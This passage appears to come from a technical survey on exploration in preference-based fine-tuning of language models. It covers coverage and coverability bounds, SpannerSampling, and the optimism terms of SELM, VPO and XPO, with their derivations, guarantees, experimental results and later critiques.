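With a single prompt, coverability is the sum, over all responses, of the highest probability that any candidate gives to each response. In the two-response example, one candidate gives the better response a probability of nearly 1 and the other does the same for the worse response, so the coverability is just under 2. Setting $\mu$ to an even mixture of the two responses achieves this value. At $\beta = 0.01$ the coverage coefficient is about 268,000, but the coverability is still below 2. The coverage coefficient is much larger because it depends on the reference model, which may give very little probability to a response that a candidate favours, whereas $\mu$ can be chosen to suit the candidates.

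In *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022) proved that if a good $\mu$ exists, an optimistic algorithm can achieve regret that grows with $\sqrt{C_{\text{cov}}\,T}$ without knowing $\mu$. XPO, the optimistic version of DPO that Xie and colleagues proposed in 2024, has the same kind of guarantee.

But coverability can be large. If each of a million candidate policies concentrates on a different path, the coverability is about a million, and the learner has to try the paths more or less one by one, as in the scattered-path example of Song and colleagues. Optimism has the largest advantage over passive exploration when the reference model is poor but the plausible alternatives are few or overlap heavily.

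Coverage also changes during training. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, object that Proposition 2.1 describes only the wait for a first useful sample. They show that if each batch exceeds a threshold set by coverage, online DPO moves to a policy with better coverage, which makes the next batch more informative. Cutting the error from 0.1 to 0.01 then takes roughly twice as many labels, whereas a learner that samples only from the original model can need 100 times as many. Online DPO needs no exploration bonus to do this, but its first batch must still be large enough to make up for the reference model's poor coverage. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) examines the opposite risk, that training destroys coverage the base model had, and which algorithms avoid it.

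### Few labels, many samples

The guarantee for XPO covers the number of labels but not the computation needed to decide which responses to label. Foster and colleagues count the two separately. The learner cannot list all the responses and must make a sampling query to see each one. A reward query gives the response's value. In their weaker setting the learner can sample only from the reference model, while in the stronger one it can sample from any candidate policy. The running time is at least the number of sampling queries.

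The candidate policies have the form

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\langle \theta,\, \phi(x, y) \rangle / \beta}$$

where $\phi(x, y)$ is a list of $d$ numbers describing the response, called its features, and $\theta$ is a list of $d$ weights to learn. This is similar to training only the last layer of a language model.

Few labels can be enough because the $d$ weights determine the difference in reward between any two responses. With 20 features and no noise, 20 well-chosen pairs are enough to find all the weights, and therefore to rank every response, including ones nobody has sampled. Noise raises the number of pairs needed, but that number still depends on $d$ and not on how many responses exist. The weights show which features a good response would have, but the learner still has to get a model to write one.

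Foster and colleagues prove that this second step can be very expensive. In the worst case, with differences in reward of at most 1, any algorithm that labels fewer than an eighth of all possible responses needs a number of samples of at least the order of

$$\min\left\{ e^{\beta^2 d/2},\; e^{1/(2\beta)},\; C \right\}$$

where $C$ is the largest coverage coefficient that the algorithm must handle. The proof hides one good response that the reference model rarely writes. The learner can search for weights that make this response likely, which takes exponentially many queries in $d$, or it can draw about $C$ responses from the reference model and wait. At $\beta = 0.02$ with 125,000 features, the first two terms are both about $7 \times 10^{10}$. If $C$ is a million, the learner therefore needs on the order of a million samples, however few labels it uses.

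Optimism can therefore make the number of labels needed independent of coverage, but the amount of computation still depends on it. If the base model rarely produces good answers, a learner may have enough labels to identify a good answer but still be unable to generate one in a reasonable time.

When a checker only marks answers right or wrong, even the saving in labels can disappear. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies a similar linear model in which each prompt has one correct response, and the checker returns 1 for that response and 0 for all others. A wrong answer then gives almost no information about the right one, whereas a graded reward for a mediocre response helps to estimate the weights. If the base model gives the correct response a probability of $\alpha$, the number of checks needed grows roughly as $1/\alpha$. On problems where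 the base model does no better than random guessing, this number can grow exponentially with the length of the response. The paper's lower bound applies to every algorithm that learns from such checks.

### Searching before labelling

Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, whose computation depends on coverage in the way the lower bound requires. It does most of its exploration by drawing many samples from the unchanged reference model and choosing among them:

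1. For each prompt, draw many pairs of responses from the reference model. Request rewards for a pair only if the difference between its features points in a direction that the labelled pairs do not yet cover well.
2. Fit the reward weights to the labels collected so far.
3. For a new prompt, draw one response for comparison. Then keep drawing others, accepting each with a probability that rises exponentially with its predicted advantage over the first. If the first stage left the relevant features poorly covered, treat the predicted advantage as zero.
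4. Label the accepted response and the comparison response, refit the weights and repeat from step 3.

The first step keeps the number of labels small because, once the algorithm has labelled pairs in all the important directions, it can draw another million responses and discard nearly all of them without labelling them. The number of labels depends on $d$, $\beta$ and the target error, but not on $C$. The number of samples grows in proportion to $C$ and to the square of the number of labels.

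Even after training, each answer requires on the order of $C$ draws, because the final policy consists of the reference model together with the procedure in step 3. This is tolerable if $C$ is 100 but hardly practical if $C$ is a million.

How much the algorithm saves depends on how much work each label takes. When a human expert must read each proof, replacing thousands of labels with millions of samples could be worthwhile. But checking a numerical answer with a program takes far less compute than generating the solution, so skipping the check saves almost nothing. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) describes its method for choosing varied samples as a simplified, practical adaptation of this algorithm.

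### The limits of changing only the training loss

XPO and similar methods explore by changing the loss. They compute a new policy from the data so far, sample responses from it and label them. Foster and colleagues call such methods proper, meaning that every labelled response is drawn from one of the candidate policies. SpannerSampling is improper because it filters its samples before labelling them.

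They also show that no proper method can be efficient in both labels and computation on every problem in this linear setting, even if the running time may grow polynomially with $e^{1/\beta}$, the largest possible coverage coefficient when rewards differ by at most 1. SpannerSampling, which is not a proper method, meets both requirements under the same conditions.

The proof turns a hard logic puzzle into a training problem. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each requiring certain variables to be true or false, and the task is to satisfy as many clauses as possible. Each informative response corresponds to a clause, and one further "empty" response carries no information. Every candidate policy puts almost all its probability on the empty response unless its weights encode a good solution to the puzzle. A proper method that uses few labels will therefore keep labelling the empty response unless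 it solves the puzzle first. SpannerSampling avoids this by drawing many responses from the reference model, ignoring the empty ones and labelling the rest.

The result depends on the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used but unproved conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time even for algorithms that use randomness. It also concerns the worst case. Developers routinely train neural networks on losses that they have no general guarantee of minimising efficiently, so an optimism term may still work well on real problems. But the theorem rules out a general guarantee that XPO is computationally efficient in this setting. XPO's bound on labels assumes that each round finds the policy that minimises the optimistic loss, and finding that policy can be intractable.

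### Coverage one step at a time

Coverage can look much better when measured token by token. Suppose the optimal policy gives every token in a 100-token response twice the probability that the reference model does. The probability ratio for the whole response is then $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, but the ratio for each token is only 2.

Foster and colleagues give a second algorithm whose computation depends on the token-level ratio. It restarts generation from partial responses and learns the weights for each position from last to first. It needs rewards only for complete responses, but it assumes that the optimal policy has the linear form at every token. A linear reward doesn't guarantee this. They present the algorithm as a proof of concept.

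Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu reach a similar conclusion by assuming more feedback. If a checker can confirm after each token that the response is still on the correct path, the learner can find one correct token before trying the next. For a 20-token response with ten options at each position, the worst case falls from about $10^{20}$ checks to about 200. This approach requires a checker that is never wrong about an unfinished solution, which is much harder to build than one that compares final answers.

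## Adding an optimism term to direct preference optimisation

In May 2024, three groups independently proposed almost the same way to make online DPO explore deliberately. Each method adds one term to the DPO loss and leaves the rest of the training procedure largely unchanged. The methods are SELM (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024, *Self-Exploring Language Models*), VPO (Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues, 2024, *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*), and exploratory preference optimisation, or XPO (Xie and colleagues). Their derivations start from different places but reach the same term. The proofs differ in strength, and each group's experiments depart from its theory in a different way.

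### Rewards that fit the data and allow a high value

UCB1 requires a confidence interval for each arm's average reward, but nobody has a reliable way to compute one for a neural network reward model. Mei and colleagues therefore use an idea from adaptive control that dates from 1982. Among the reward functions that explain the data about equally well, the learner picks one under which the best policy would earn a high reward, then acts as if it were correct.

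In symbols, the learner solves

$$\min_r \; \big\{ L(r) - \alpha\, J^*(r) \big\}, \qquad J^*(r) = \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $L(r)$ measures how badly the reward function $r$ fits the preference labels under the Bradley-Terry model, and $J^*(r)$ is the highest KL-penalised value that any policy could achieve if $r$ were the true reward. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the optimism, and at $\alpha = 0$ the learner only fits the data.

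In the two-response case from the previous section, the reference model writes an unfamiliar answer once in 518 attempts and a familiar one otherwise, and $\beta = 0.02$. Suppose the learner has so far compared the familiar answer only with itself. Its data are then equally consistent with the unfamiliar answer being better by 1/2, equally good, or worse by 1/2. If each reward function averages zero under the reference model, the corresponding values of $J^*$ are 0.374, 0 and 0.001. The first is high because a policy that always wrote the unfamiliar answer would get a reward of 0.499 with a KL penalty of only 0.125. An optimistic learner therefore adopts the first reward function and tries the unfamiliar answer.

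VPO's calibration constraint requires the average reward to be zero under a fixed calibration policy $\pi_{\text{cal}}$. Without such a constraint, the learner could lower its objective indefinitely by raising every reward equally. For example, adding 10 to every reward raises $J^*(r)$ by 10 but leaves $L(r)$ unchanged.

### From a reward function to one extra term

As it stands, the objective looks impractical, because computing $J^*(r)$ seems to require training a new policy for every candidate reward function. The algebra behind DPO removes this difficulty:

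1. Let $\pi_r$ be the optimal policy for reward $r$. As in the derivation of DPO, $r(x,y) - \beta \log\big(\pi_r(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ equals $\beta \log Z(x)$, which is the same for every response to a given prompt.
2. $J^*(r)$ is the average of this quantity over responses written by $\pi_r$. Since the quantity is constant, averaging it over responses from $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ gives the same number.
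3. The calibration constraint makes the average of $r$ under $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ zero. Only the logarithm remains, so $J^*(r) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{cal}}}\big[\log\big(\pi_r(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)\big]$.
4. As in DPO, write the reward in terms of the policy. The reference probabilities in the new term do not change during the update, so they drop out.

The result is the ordinary DPO loss plus one term:

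$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \alpha\beta\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{cal}}}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

The second step matters most because it lets the learner compute the value of the best policy from responses it can already generate.

SELM reaches the same place from what Zhang and colleagues call a bilevel objective, because it contains one optimisation inside another:

$$\max_r \Big\{ -L(r) + \alpha \max_\pi \Big( \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \Big) \Big\}$$

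The inner problem finds the best policy for a given reward function, and the outer problem chooses the reward function. Subtracting the reward of a reference response $y'$ serves the same purpose as the calibration constraint, since a constant added to all rewards now cancels. The inner problem has the usual exact solution. Substituting the reward implied by the policy, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, makes the part involving $y$ zero and leaves only the part involving the reference responses. SELM's term is therefore the same as VPO's with $\pi_{\text{cal}} = \pi_{\text{ref}}$.

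With that choice, $J^*(r)$ equals $\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_r)$, so a reward function with a higher achievable value has an optimal policy further from the reference model. This divergence averages over responses from the reference model, whereas the usual KL penalty averages over responses from the policy.

### Why the term lowers the probability of familiar responses

XPO uses the same term with actual samples in place of the average. After $t$ rounds, it chooses the policy that minimises

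$$\alpha \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log \pi(\tilde{y}_i \mid x_i) + L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)$$

where $\tilde{y}_i$ is the response that the reference model wrote in round $i$. The sign is puzzling at first. An exploration bonus normally raises the score of something unfamiliar, but this term lowers the probability of familiar responses, some of which may be very good.

The first step of the derivation explains the sign of the optimism term. For the optimal policy, the achievable value equals $r(x,y) - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for any response. The true reward of a familiar response does not depend on the policy, so a lower log-probability for it corresponds to a higher achievable value. A policy that rarely produces familiar responses is optimal only if better ones exist. Making familiar responses less likely also makes other responses more likely. Where labels favour a familiar response, the DPO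 part of the loss opposes this shift.

In the two-response case, suppose XPO chooses between the reference model and the optimal policy, with $\alpha = 0.001$. In the first round it almost certainly draws the familiar answer twice, so the DPO loss is the same for both candidates. But the log-probability of the familiar answer is −0.002 under the reference model and −18.75 under the optimal policy, so the optimism term favours the optimal policy by 0.019. XPO therefore switches to the optimal policy and draws the unfamiliar answer in the next round.

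The unfamiliar answer is better by 1/2, so it wins a comparison with the familiar one 62 per cent of the time. If it wins, the DPO loss on that pair is 0.474 for the optimal policy and 0.693 for the reference model, and XPO stays with the optimal policy. If it loses, the optimal policy's loss rises to 0.974, which is 0.281 more than the reference model's. This deficit outweighs the accumulated bonus, so XPO returns to the reference model. The bonus then grows by 0.019 per round and exceeds the deficit after about 13 more rounds, when XPO tries the unfamiliar answer again. UCB1 returns to a neglected arm in much the same way. Passive sampling would have taken about 259 rounds on average to produce the unfamiliar answer once.

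The strength of the term matters just as much when the optimistic guess is wrong. If the unfamiliar answer were worse by 1/2, the optimal policy for the mistaken reward would incur an extra DPO loss of 0.092 per comparison on average. With $\alpha = 0.001$, this outweighs the bonus of 0.019 per round, so XPO follows the labels. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the bonus would be 0.19 per round, which exceeds the extra loss, and XPO would keep preferring the worse answer indefinitely.

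Training a real language model can also produce far more than two policies. If the data contain only familiar responses, training can reduce the optimism term without limit by pushing the probabilities of those responses towards zero. XPO's theory rules this out by bounding the ratio between the policy's probabilities and the reference model's. The term also does not determine which other responses gain the lost probability, and later critics dispute that it amounts to optimism.

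### How XPO collects its data

In each round, XPO draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference model. A judge labels the pair, and XPO refits the policy to all the pairs collected so far. At the end, XPO keeps the best policy it has produced, which it can identify with validation data.

Online DPO draws both responses from the current policy. Xie and colleagues warn that this can stop the algorithm from exploring when $\beta$ is small, even if the reference model has good coverage. One possible reason, suggested by the two-response case, is that a policy concentrated on one answer keeps producing pairs of identical responses, whereas a fixed reference model can still supply a different response for comparison.

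The theory allows the second response in each comparison to come from any fixed policy, not only the reference model. Xie and colleagues also describe a version that draws it from a mixture of all the policies so far. In that version, the optimism term lowers the probability of responses that the learner wrote in earlier rounds. This is closer to historical exploration, since a response becomes familiar once the learner has tried it.

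### DPO as implicit value estimation

Xie and colleagues derive the term token by token, without treating the response as a single arm. Let $f(s,a)$ be an estimate of how valuable it is to write token $a$ after the text $s$. It defines a policy $\pi_f$ that raises the reference model's probability for tokens with high estimates, and a value $V_f(s)$ for each piece of text, equal to $\beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{f(s,a)/\beta}$. For every complete response,

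$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_f(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = r(x,y) - V_f(x) + \sum_h \Big( f(s_h, a_h) - \big[r(s_h, a_h) + V_f(s_{h+1})\big] \Big)$$

Each term in the sum is a Bellman error, the difference between a token's estimated value and the total of its reward and the value of the resulting text. If the estimates are right, the errors are zero and the log-ratio equals the response's reward minus a constant for the prompt.

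DPO fits these log-ratios to preference labels on whole responses. In doing so, it estimates values implicitly, pushing the policy towards token values that are consistent with each other without explicitly computing them. The identity holds for each individual response only because the next state is certain once the model has chosen a token. With random transitions, the argument would fail, and Xie and colleagues doubt that the unmodified DPO loss suits such settings.

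This view also leads to their proof. For any policy $\pi$, let $e(y) = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r$ be the error in its implied reward, up to a constant for the prompt. The policy's shortfall from the optimum $\pi^*$ is then exactly

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\beta \log \pi(y \mid x) - \beta \log \pi^*(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[e(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[e(y)]$$

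XPO's extra term keeps the first expectation small. Since $\pi^*$ is one of the candidates, XPO will choose a policy that gives reference responses more probability than $\pi^*$ does only if that policy fits the labels better, and noise can account for only a limited improvement in fit. The remaining two terms measure errors on responses from the new policy and from the reference model. The labels limit errors on responses from earlier policies, and coverability limits how many times a new policy can put its probability on responses that those labels don't cover.

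### What the guarantees require

The resulting theorem bounds the shortfall of the policy that XPO returns after $T$ rounds. Ignoring constants, and with probability at least $1 - \delta$, it is at most

$$(V_{\max} + R_{\max})\, e^{2R_{\max}} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}(\Pi)\, \log(|\Pi|\, T/\delta)\, \log^2 T}{T}}$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the range of the rewards, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies and $C_{\text{cov}}(\Pi)$ is their coverability. The proof assumes that:

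- preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model;
- the candidates include the optimal KL-penalised policy;
- no candidate's log-probability for any response differs from the reference model's by more than $V_{\max}/\beta$;
- each round finds the exact minimum of the loss.

It also sets $\alpha$ in proportion to $\beta/\sqrt{T}$, using a value of the coverability that nobody knows for a real language model.

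Halving the error takes about four times as many labels. The factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ is 7.4 if rewards range from 0 to 1, but about 22,000 if they range from 0 to 5. This factor arises because, under the Bradley-Terry model, when one response almost always wins, further labels give little information about how much better it is.

The bound is distinctive because it has no factor such as $e^{1/\beta}$. In the two-response case, $V_{\max}$ is about 0.375 and coverability is below 2, so a small $\beta$ does not loosen the bound. But the optimism term also makes the loss non-convex, so training can settle in a poor local minimum. Xie and colleagues expect this problem to worsen as $\beta$ approaches zero, where the theoretical advantage over online DPO is largest.

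VPO's guarantee is weaker in this respect. It assumes that rewards are a linear function of $d$ known features, with weights no larger than $C$, and bounds the total regret by a quantity of order

$$e^{2C + C/\beta} \sqrt{\kappa\, d\, T}$$

where $\kappa$ is the largest ratio of $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Regret grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, as it does for standard bandit algorithms, but the constant in front can be enormous. For $C = 1$, the exponential factor is about 163,000 at $\beta = 0.1$ and $4 \times 10^{22}$ at $\beta = 0.02$. The theorem therefore cannot show that VPO avoids the delay that affects online DPO when $\beta$ is small.

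The first version of SELM had no such theorem. Zhang and colleagues later added one, using XPO's proof technique, for a version of the algorithm closer to XPO than the one they trained. Their regret bound contains the factor $e^{R_{\max}}$, where $R_{\max}$ limits the log-ratio itself rather than its product with $\beta$, so a small $\beta$ can again make the factor large. In the two-response case, the log-ratio reaches 18.75, which makes the factor about 140 million.

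Zhang and colleagues also argue that their term is selective. They write that DPO tends to make the reference model's responses less likely and to favour unseen text indiscriminately, whereas SELM specifically avoids responses with low implied reward. Their theorem shows that the policy with the lowest implied reward, allowing for a KL penalty, is always the reference model. However, the implied reward is defined relative to the reference model, so the theorem holds for any policy, including one that has learned nothing, and does not establish that the responses losing probability have low true rewards.

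### Optimism online, pessimism offline

VPO can also run with the opposite sign. In online training, the learner can test an attractive guess by collecting more labels, so optimism makes sense. An offline learner can never check, and a reward function that overrates unseen responses will simply lead it astray. Mei and colleagues therefore subtract the extra term from the loss in the offline case:

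$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) - \alpha\beta\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{cal}}}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

Training that raises the probability of responses from the calibration policy is provably equivalent to choosing the policy with the best worst-case value across reward functions that explain the data reasonably well. Its shortfall relative to the optimal policy then shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of labelled pairs, provided that the data cover the kinds of response the optimal policy would write.

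The calibration policy fixes the level of the rewards and also determines which responses the term acts on. If it is the reference model, the offline term penalises drift from that model. If it is the distribution of preferred answers in the data, the term becomes ordinary supervised training on those answers. Mei and colleagues point out that practitioners were already adding similar terms to DPO to stop preferred answers from becoming less likely.

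### What the experiments actually trained

None of the three papers tested its optimistic method on language models in exactly the form its theory describes. The main differences concern which responses lose probability:

| Method | In the theory | In the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| SELM | Responses from the reference model | Responses from the previous round's policy, which becomes the new reference model |
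| VPO | Responses from a fixed calibration policy | Rejected answers collected during training |
| XPO | Responses from a fixed reference model | Responses in the current preference data |

SELM starts each round with prompts that already have a preferred and a rejected response. The model writes one new response to each prompt, a small ranking model orders all three, and training uses the best and the worst. The optimism term lowers the probability of the new response, even when that response ranks first and the DPO loss raises its probability relative to the rejected one.

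VPO's choice of rejected answers is further from the original idea, because the term then further penalises responses that lost a comparison, whether or not they were familiar. The rejected answers also come from the policy being trained, although the theory requires a calibration policy that does not depend on the algorithm.

For XPO, Xie and colleagues drew both responses from the current policy, a sampling rule they warn against in their analysis. They set $\alpha$ to 0.00001 in the first round, half that in the second and zero in the third. The third round was therefore ordinary DPO, but its data came from a policy trained with the optimism term in the first two rounds. To keep training stable, they also limited the log-ratio in the exploration term to between −500 and 500.

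### Results on chat

All three papers report gains on open-ended instructions, where another model judges the answers. AlpacaEval 2.0 gives the percentage of answers that the judge prefers to those of a fixed comparison model, here with a correction for length. SELM and XPO each ran three rounds alongside an iterative DPO baseline with the same amount of data:

| Starting model and method | DPO, rounds 1 to 3 | With optimism, rounds 1 to 3 |
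|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, SELM | 20.53, 22.12, 22.19 | 20.52, 21.84, 24.25 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SELM | 30.89, 33.91, 33.17 | 31.09, 33.53, 34.67 |
| Llama-3-8B, XPO | 23.27, 23.68, 27.33 | 22.14, 24.65, 29.35 |

The optimistic versions finish 1.5 to 2.1 points ahead, with little or no benefit in the first round. XPO also finishes 2.3 points ahead on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. But Xie and colleagues caution that win rates can differ by 3 to 4 points between training runs with different random seeds. Every gain in the table is smaller than that, and XPO's results come from one run of each method.

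To give SELM a strong baseline, Zhang and colleagues tuned the batch size, learning rate and number of rounds for iterative DPO, then reused those settings for SELM and searched only over $\alpha$. On MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations out of 10, SELM averaged 7.61 over three runs with Zephyr, compared with 7.46 for iterative DPO. With Llama, the averages were 8.25 and 8.18. For Zephyr, they found that $\alpha = 0.0001$ behaved much like DPO and that large values made SELM less effective. They chose 0.001 for Zephyr but 0.0001 for Llama, so the Llama comparison may involve very little optimism.

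They also report that a larger $\alpha$ moved the model's responses towards higher rewards. Those rewards came from the same ranking model that supplied the training labels, so the shift could partly reflect a closer fit to that model's preferences.

The clearest evidence for VPO comes from small simulated bandits with 10 or 50 options, averaged over 50 runs. With a suitable $\alpha$, VPO had slightly higher regret than a learner that only fits the data in the first 100 rounds and lower regret in the long run, as one would expect if early exploration improved later choices. These experiments used $\beta$ of 1 or 5, far above the small values at which passive exploration fails.

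With language models, VPO's advantage is harder to see. Mei and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model to summarise posts, with a larger one as the judge. The optimistic runs fluctuated more than online DPO but ended ahead, and the larger of two values of $\alpha$ did better. For a second test, they used SELM's Zephyr setup and took the DPO scores from SELM's paper. VPO scored 22.53 on AlpacaEval after the first round and 22.15 after the third, against DPO's best of 22.19. On MT-Bench, VPO's best score was 7.62, against 7.55 for DPO. They tried VPO with two ways of ranking responses, and these scores come from the better one, so a lead this small is weak evidence.

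The XPO paper also reports that XPO needs less data, because its final model performed nearly as well as one that used four times as many sampled responses. This comparison doesn't show that optimism made the difference, since the iterative DPO baseline used the same amount of data as XPO and scored 24.9 on Arena-Hard, compared with 23.1 for the larger run.

### Results on reasoning

The evidence on reasoning is thinner. Both SELM and XPO report accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

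| Starting model and method | Before these rounds | DPO, rounds 1 to 3 | With optimism, rounds 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, SELM | 47.2 | 45.5, 44.9, 43.2 | 46.3, 46.2, 43.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SELM | 76.7 | 78.5, 79.4, 80.1 | 78.7, 79.3, 80.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, XPO | 73.46 | 77.79, 72.10, 72.93 | 76.57, 75.51, 75.97 |

After three rounds, XPO leads iterative DPO by 3.04 points, or about 40 of the 1,319 test questions. However, DPO's first round produced the best score in that comparison, 77.79. DPO then lost nearly 5 points, while XPO lost less than 1. XPO seems to have limited a decline in mathematical ability during further chat training, but stopping after one round of DPO would have produced a better model for mathematics.

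The same pattern is weaker with Zephyr. Both methods lost accuracy over the three rounds, and SELM ended 0.6 points above DPO. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the two methods ended with the same accuracy, which is consistent with the very small $\alpha$ in that run.

On other tests, XPO's advantage over DPO is inconsistent. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, XPO scored 29.49 and DPO 28.73, both below the starting model's 30.37. But XPO scored 56.23 to DPO's 57.00 on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, and was also slightly behind on three tests of common sense and truthfulness. If optimism had made the model better at finding new lines of reasoning, its scores would probably have improved more consistently.

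A general preference model or ranker supplied the labels for these runs, and no program checked whether a mathematical solution was correct. Any change in GSM8K scores was therefore a side effect of training for chat. None of the three papers reports pass@k or the number of distinct solutions, so the results can't show whether the optimistic models found reasoning paths that the DPO models missed.

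VPO's only experiment on reasoning questions tests pessimism. Mei and colleagues trained Llama 2 and Flan-T5 models on ARC-Challenge, pairing each correct choice with the three wrong ones. DPO's accuracy dropped sharply after about 1,000 steps, while VPO's remained steady. Their calibration policy consisted of the correct answers, so the extra term was in effect supervised training on those answers. The models also replied with a single letter and no written reasoning, so there were no reasoning paths to explore.

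### How the work developed

These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are small by current standards and GSM8K is too easy to distinguish strong models. In the version of the XPO paper published in 2025, Xie and colleagues omit the language model experiments and describe their focus as purely theoretical. They add a guarantee for training with large batches, which is closer to the usual practice of running a few rounds with many pairs in each.

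Later work has built more on the mathematics of these methods than on their original training runs. The revised SELM paper adapted XPO's proof, and some of VPO's creators extended the same bias towards high-value explanations to multi-player games. Foster and colleagues, a group that includes some of XPO's creators, later studied the computation that XPO's theorem leaves out. Other researchers have since compared the three methods directly and questioned whether their shared optimism term favours unfamiliar answers.

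## Whether the optimism terms reward unfamiliar answers

SELM, VPO and XPO all lower the probability of familiar responses, on the argument that this makes the learner optimistic about unfamiliar ones. Li, Oh and Li dispute this in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025; published at ICLR 2026). They prove that the general formula behind these methods, taken literally, has no effect on the policy under the usual KL penalty. Under several other penalties, it pulls the policy back towards the reference model. They also propose a replacement and compare it with all three methods.

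### A bonus that cancels out

The formula rewards the learner for choosing a reward function $r$ with a high achievable value $J^*(r)$, the best KL-penalised value that any policy could reach if $r$ were true. For a single prompt, this value is

$$J^*(r) = \beta \log Z(x), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Adding a constant $c$ to every reward for the prompt multiplies each term in the sum by $e^{c/\beta}$, so the bonus rises by $c$. The optimal policy does not change, because its formula divides by this sum, $Z(x)$, and the factor cancels. The preference loss does not change either. A learner can therefore make the bonus arbitrarily large with any policy, so the bonus does not favour one policy over another.

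In the earlier two-response case with $\beta = 0.02$, a reward of 0 for the familiar answer and 0.5 for the unfamiliar one gives a bonus of 0.375. Swapping the two rewards raises the bonus to 0.500, even though the optimal policy then almost never writes the unfamiliar answer. Adding 0.2 to both rewards in the first case makes its bonus larger than that of the swapped case.

Li and colleagues state this result as a lemma about DPO. They write the reward as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, as DPO does. The sum $Z(x)$ then becomes the sum of the policy's probabilities, which is 1, so its logarithm is 0 and only the ordinary DPO loss remains. But this substitution also fixes the reward's additive constant. Reward functions that differ only by this constant lead to the same policy, and DPO uses the one with a bonus of zero. Fixing the constant differently would give a different bonus, so the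 lemma applies to a method only if that method leaves the constant free or fixes it as DPO does.

### Other penalties for drift

The KL penalty is one of many ways to charge for distance from the reference model. Li and colleagues also consider the alpha-divergences, a family indexed by a number $s$ between 0 and 1. The usual KL penalty corresponds to $s = 1$, the Hellinger distance to $s = 1/2$, and the KL divergence with its two arguments swapped, known as forward KL, to $s = 0$. Let $u = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. After a substitution like DPO's, the bonus becomes

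$$\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{u^s - 1}{s}\right]$$

with $\log u$ in place of the fraction at $s = 0$. At $s = 1$ the average is zero for every policy, which is the cancellation above. For smaller $s$ the function of $u$ is concave. Since the average of $u$ under the reference model is always 1, the bonus is largest when $u = 1$ for every response, meaning that the policy matches the reference model exactly.

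The optimism term's upward pull on a response is proportional to $(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi)^{1-s}$. Suppose the reference model gives two responses probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, and the current policy gives each 50 per cent. Under forward KL, the pull is 1.8 on the familiar response and 0.2 on the unfamiliar one. Because probabilities must sum to one, the familiar response becomes more likely and the unfamiliar one less likely.

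Li and colleagues extend this claim to other divergences, including Pearson $\chi^2$, but it fails for Pearson $\chi^2$. They prove that the bonus is stationary when the policy matches the reference model, but not that this point is a maximum. For Pearson $\chi^2$, the bonus is proportional to the divergence itself, which is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so it pushes the policy away from the reference model.

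### How the three methods fix the constant

None of the three methods optimises the formula in the lemma. Zhang and colleagues subtract the reward of a reference response in SELM, so any added constant cancels. The loss derived for XPO likewise depends on the log-probabilities of reference responses. Li and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the losses these methods actually use remain effective, which they attribute to each method's adaptations of the formula.

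VPO's calibration constraint, which sets the average reward under the calibration policy to zero, also removes the problem by design. The average is over both prompts and responses, so the constants can still differ between prompts, but they must average to zero, so they don't change the total bonus. The ranking of reward functions no longer depends on an arbitrary constant, and the lemma does not apply to VPO as originally defined.

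Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, interpret the constraint the same way and treat SELM and XPO as further cases of it.

Li and colleagues also object that the rejected answers VPO uses in practice do not have an average reward of zero. This objection is weak, because adding a constant to every reward leaves the preferences unchanged, and one can always choose that constant to make the average zero over any fixed set of answers. The rejected answers also depend on the policy being trained, which is a more serious departure from the theory.

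They also argue that SELM's adaptation does not extend beyond the KL penalty. The loss does become more complicated, but the bonus still favours moving away from the reference model under any of these divergences, provided rewards are calibrated to average zero under that model. Keeping the reference model then earns zero and incurs no penalty, so the best achievable value is at least zero, and it is higher only if the best policy differs from the reference model.

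### Exploring without learning much

Even with the constant fixed, a learner can be optimistic about the right answers and still request uninformative comparisons. Li and Yan prove this with two small bandit problems.

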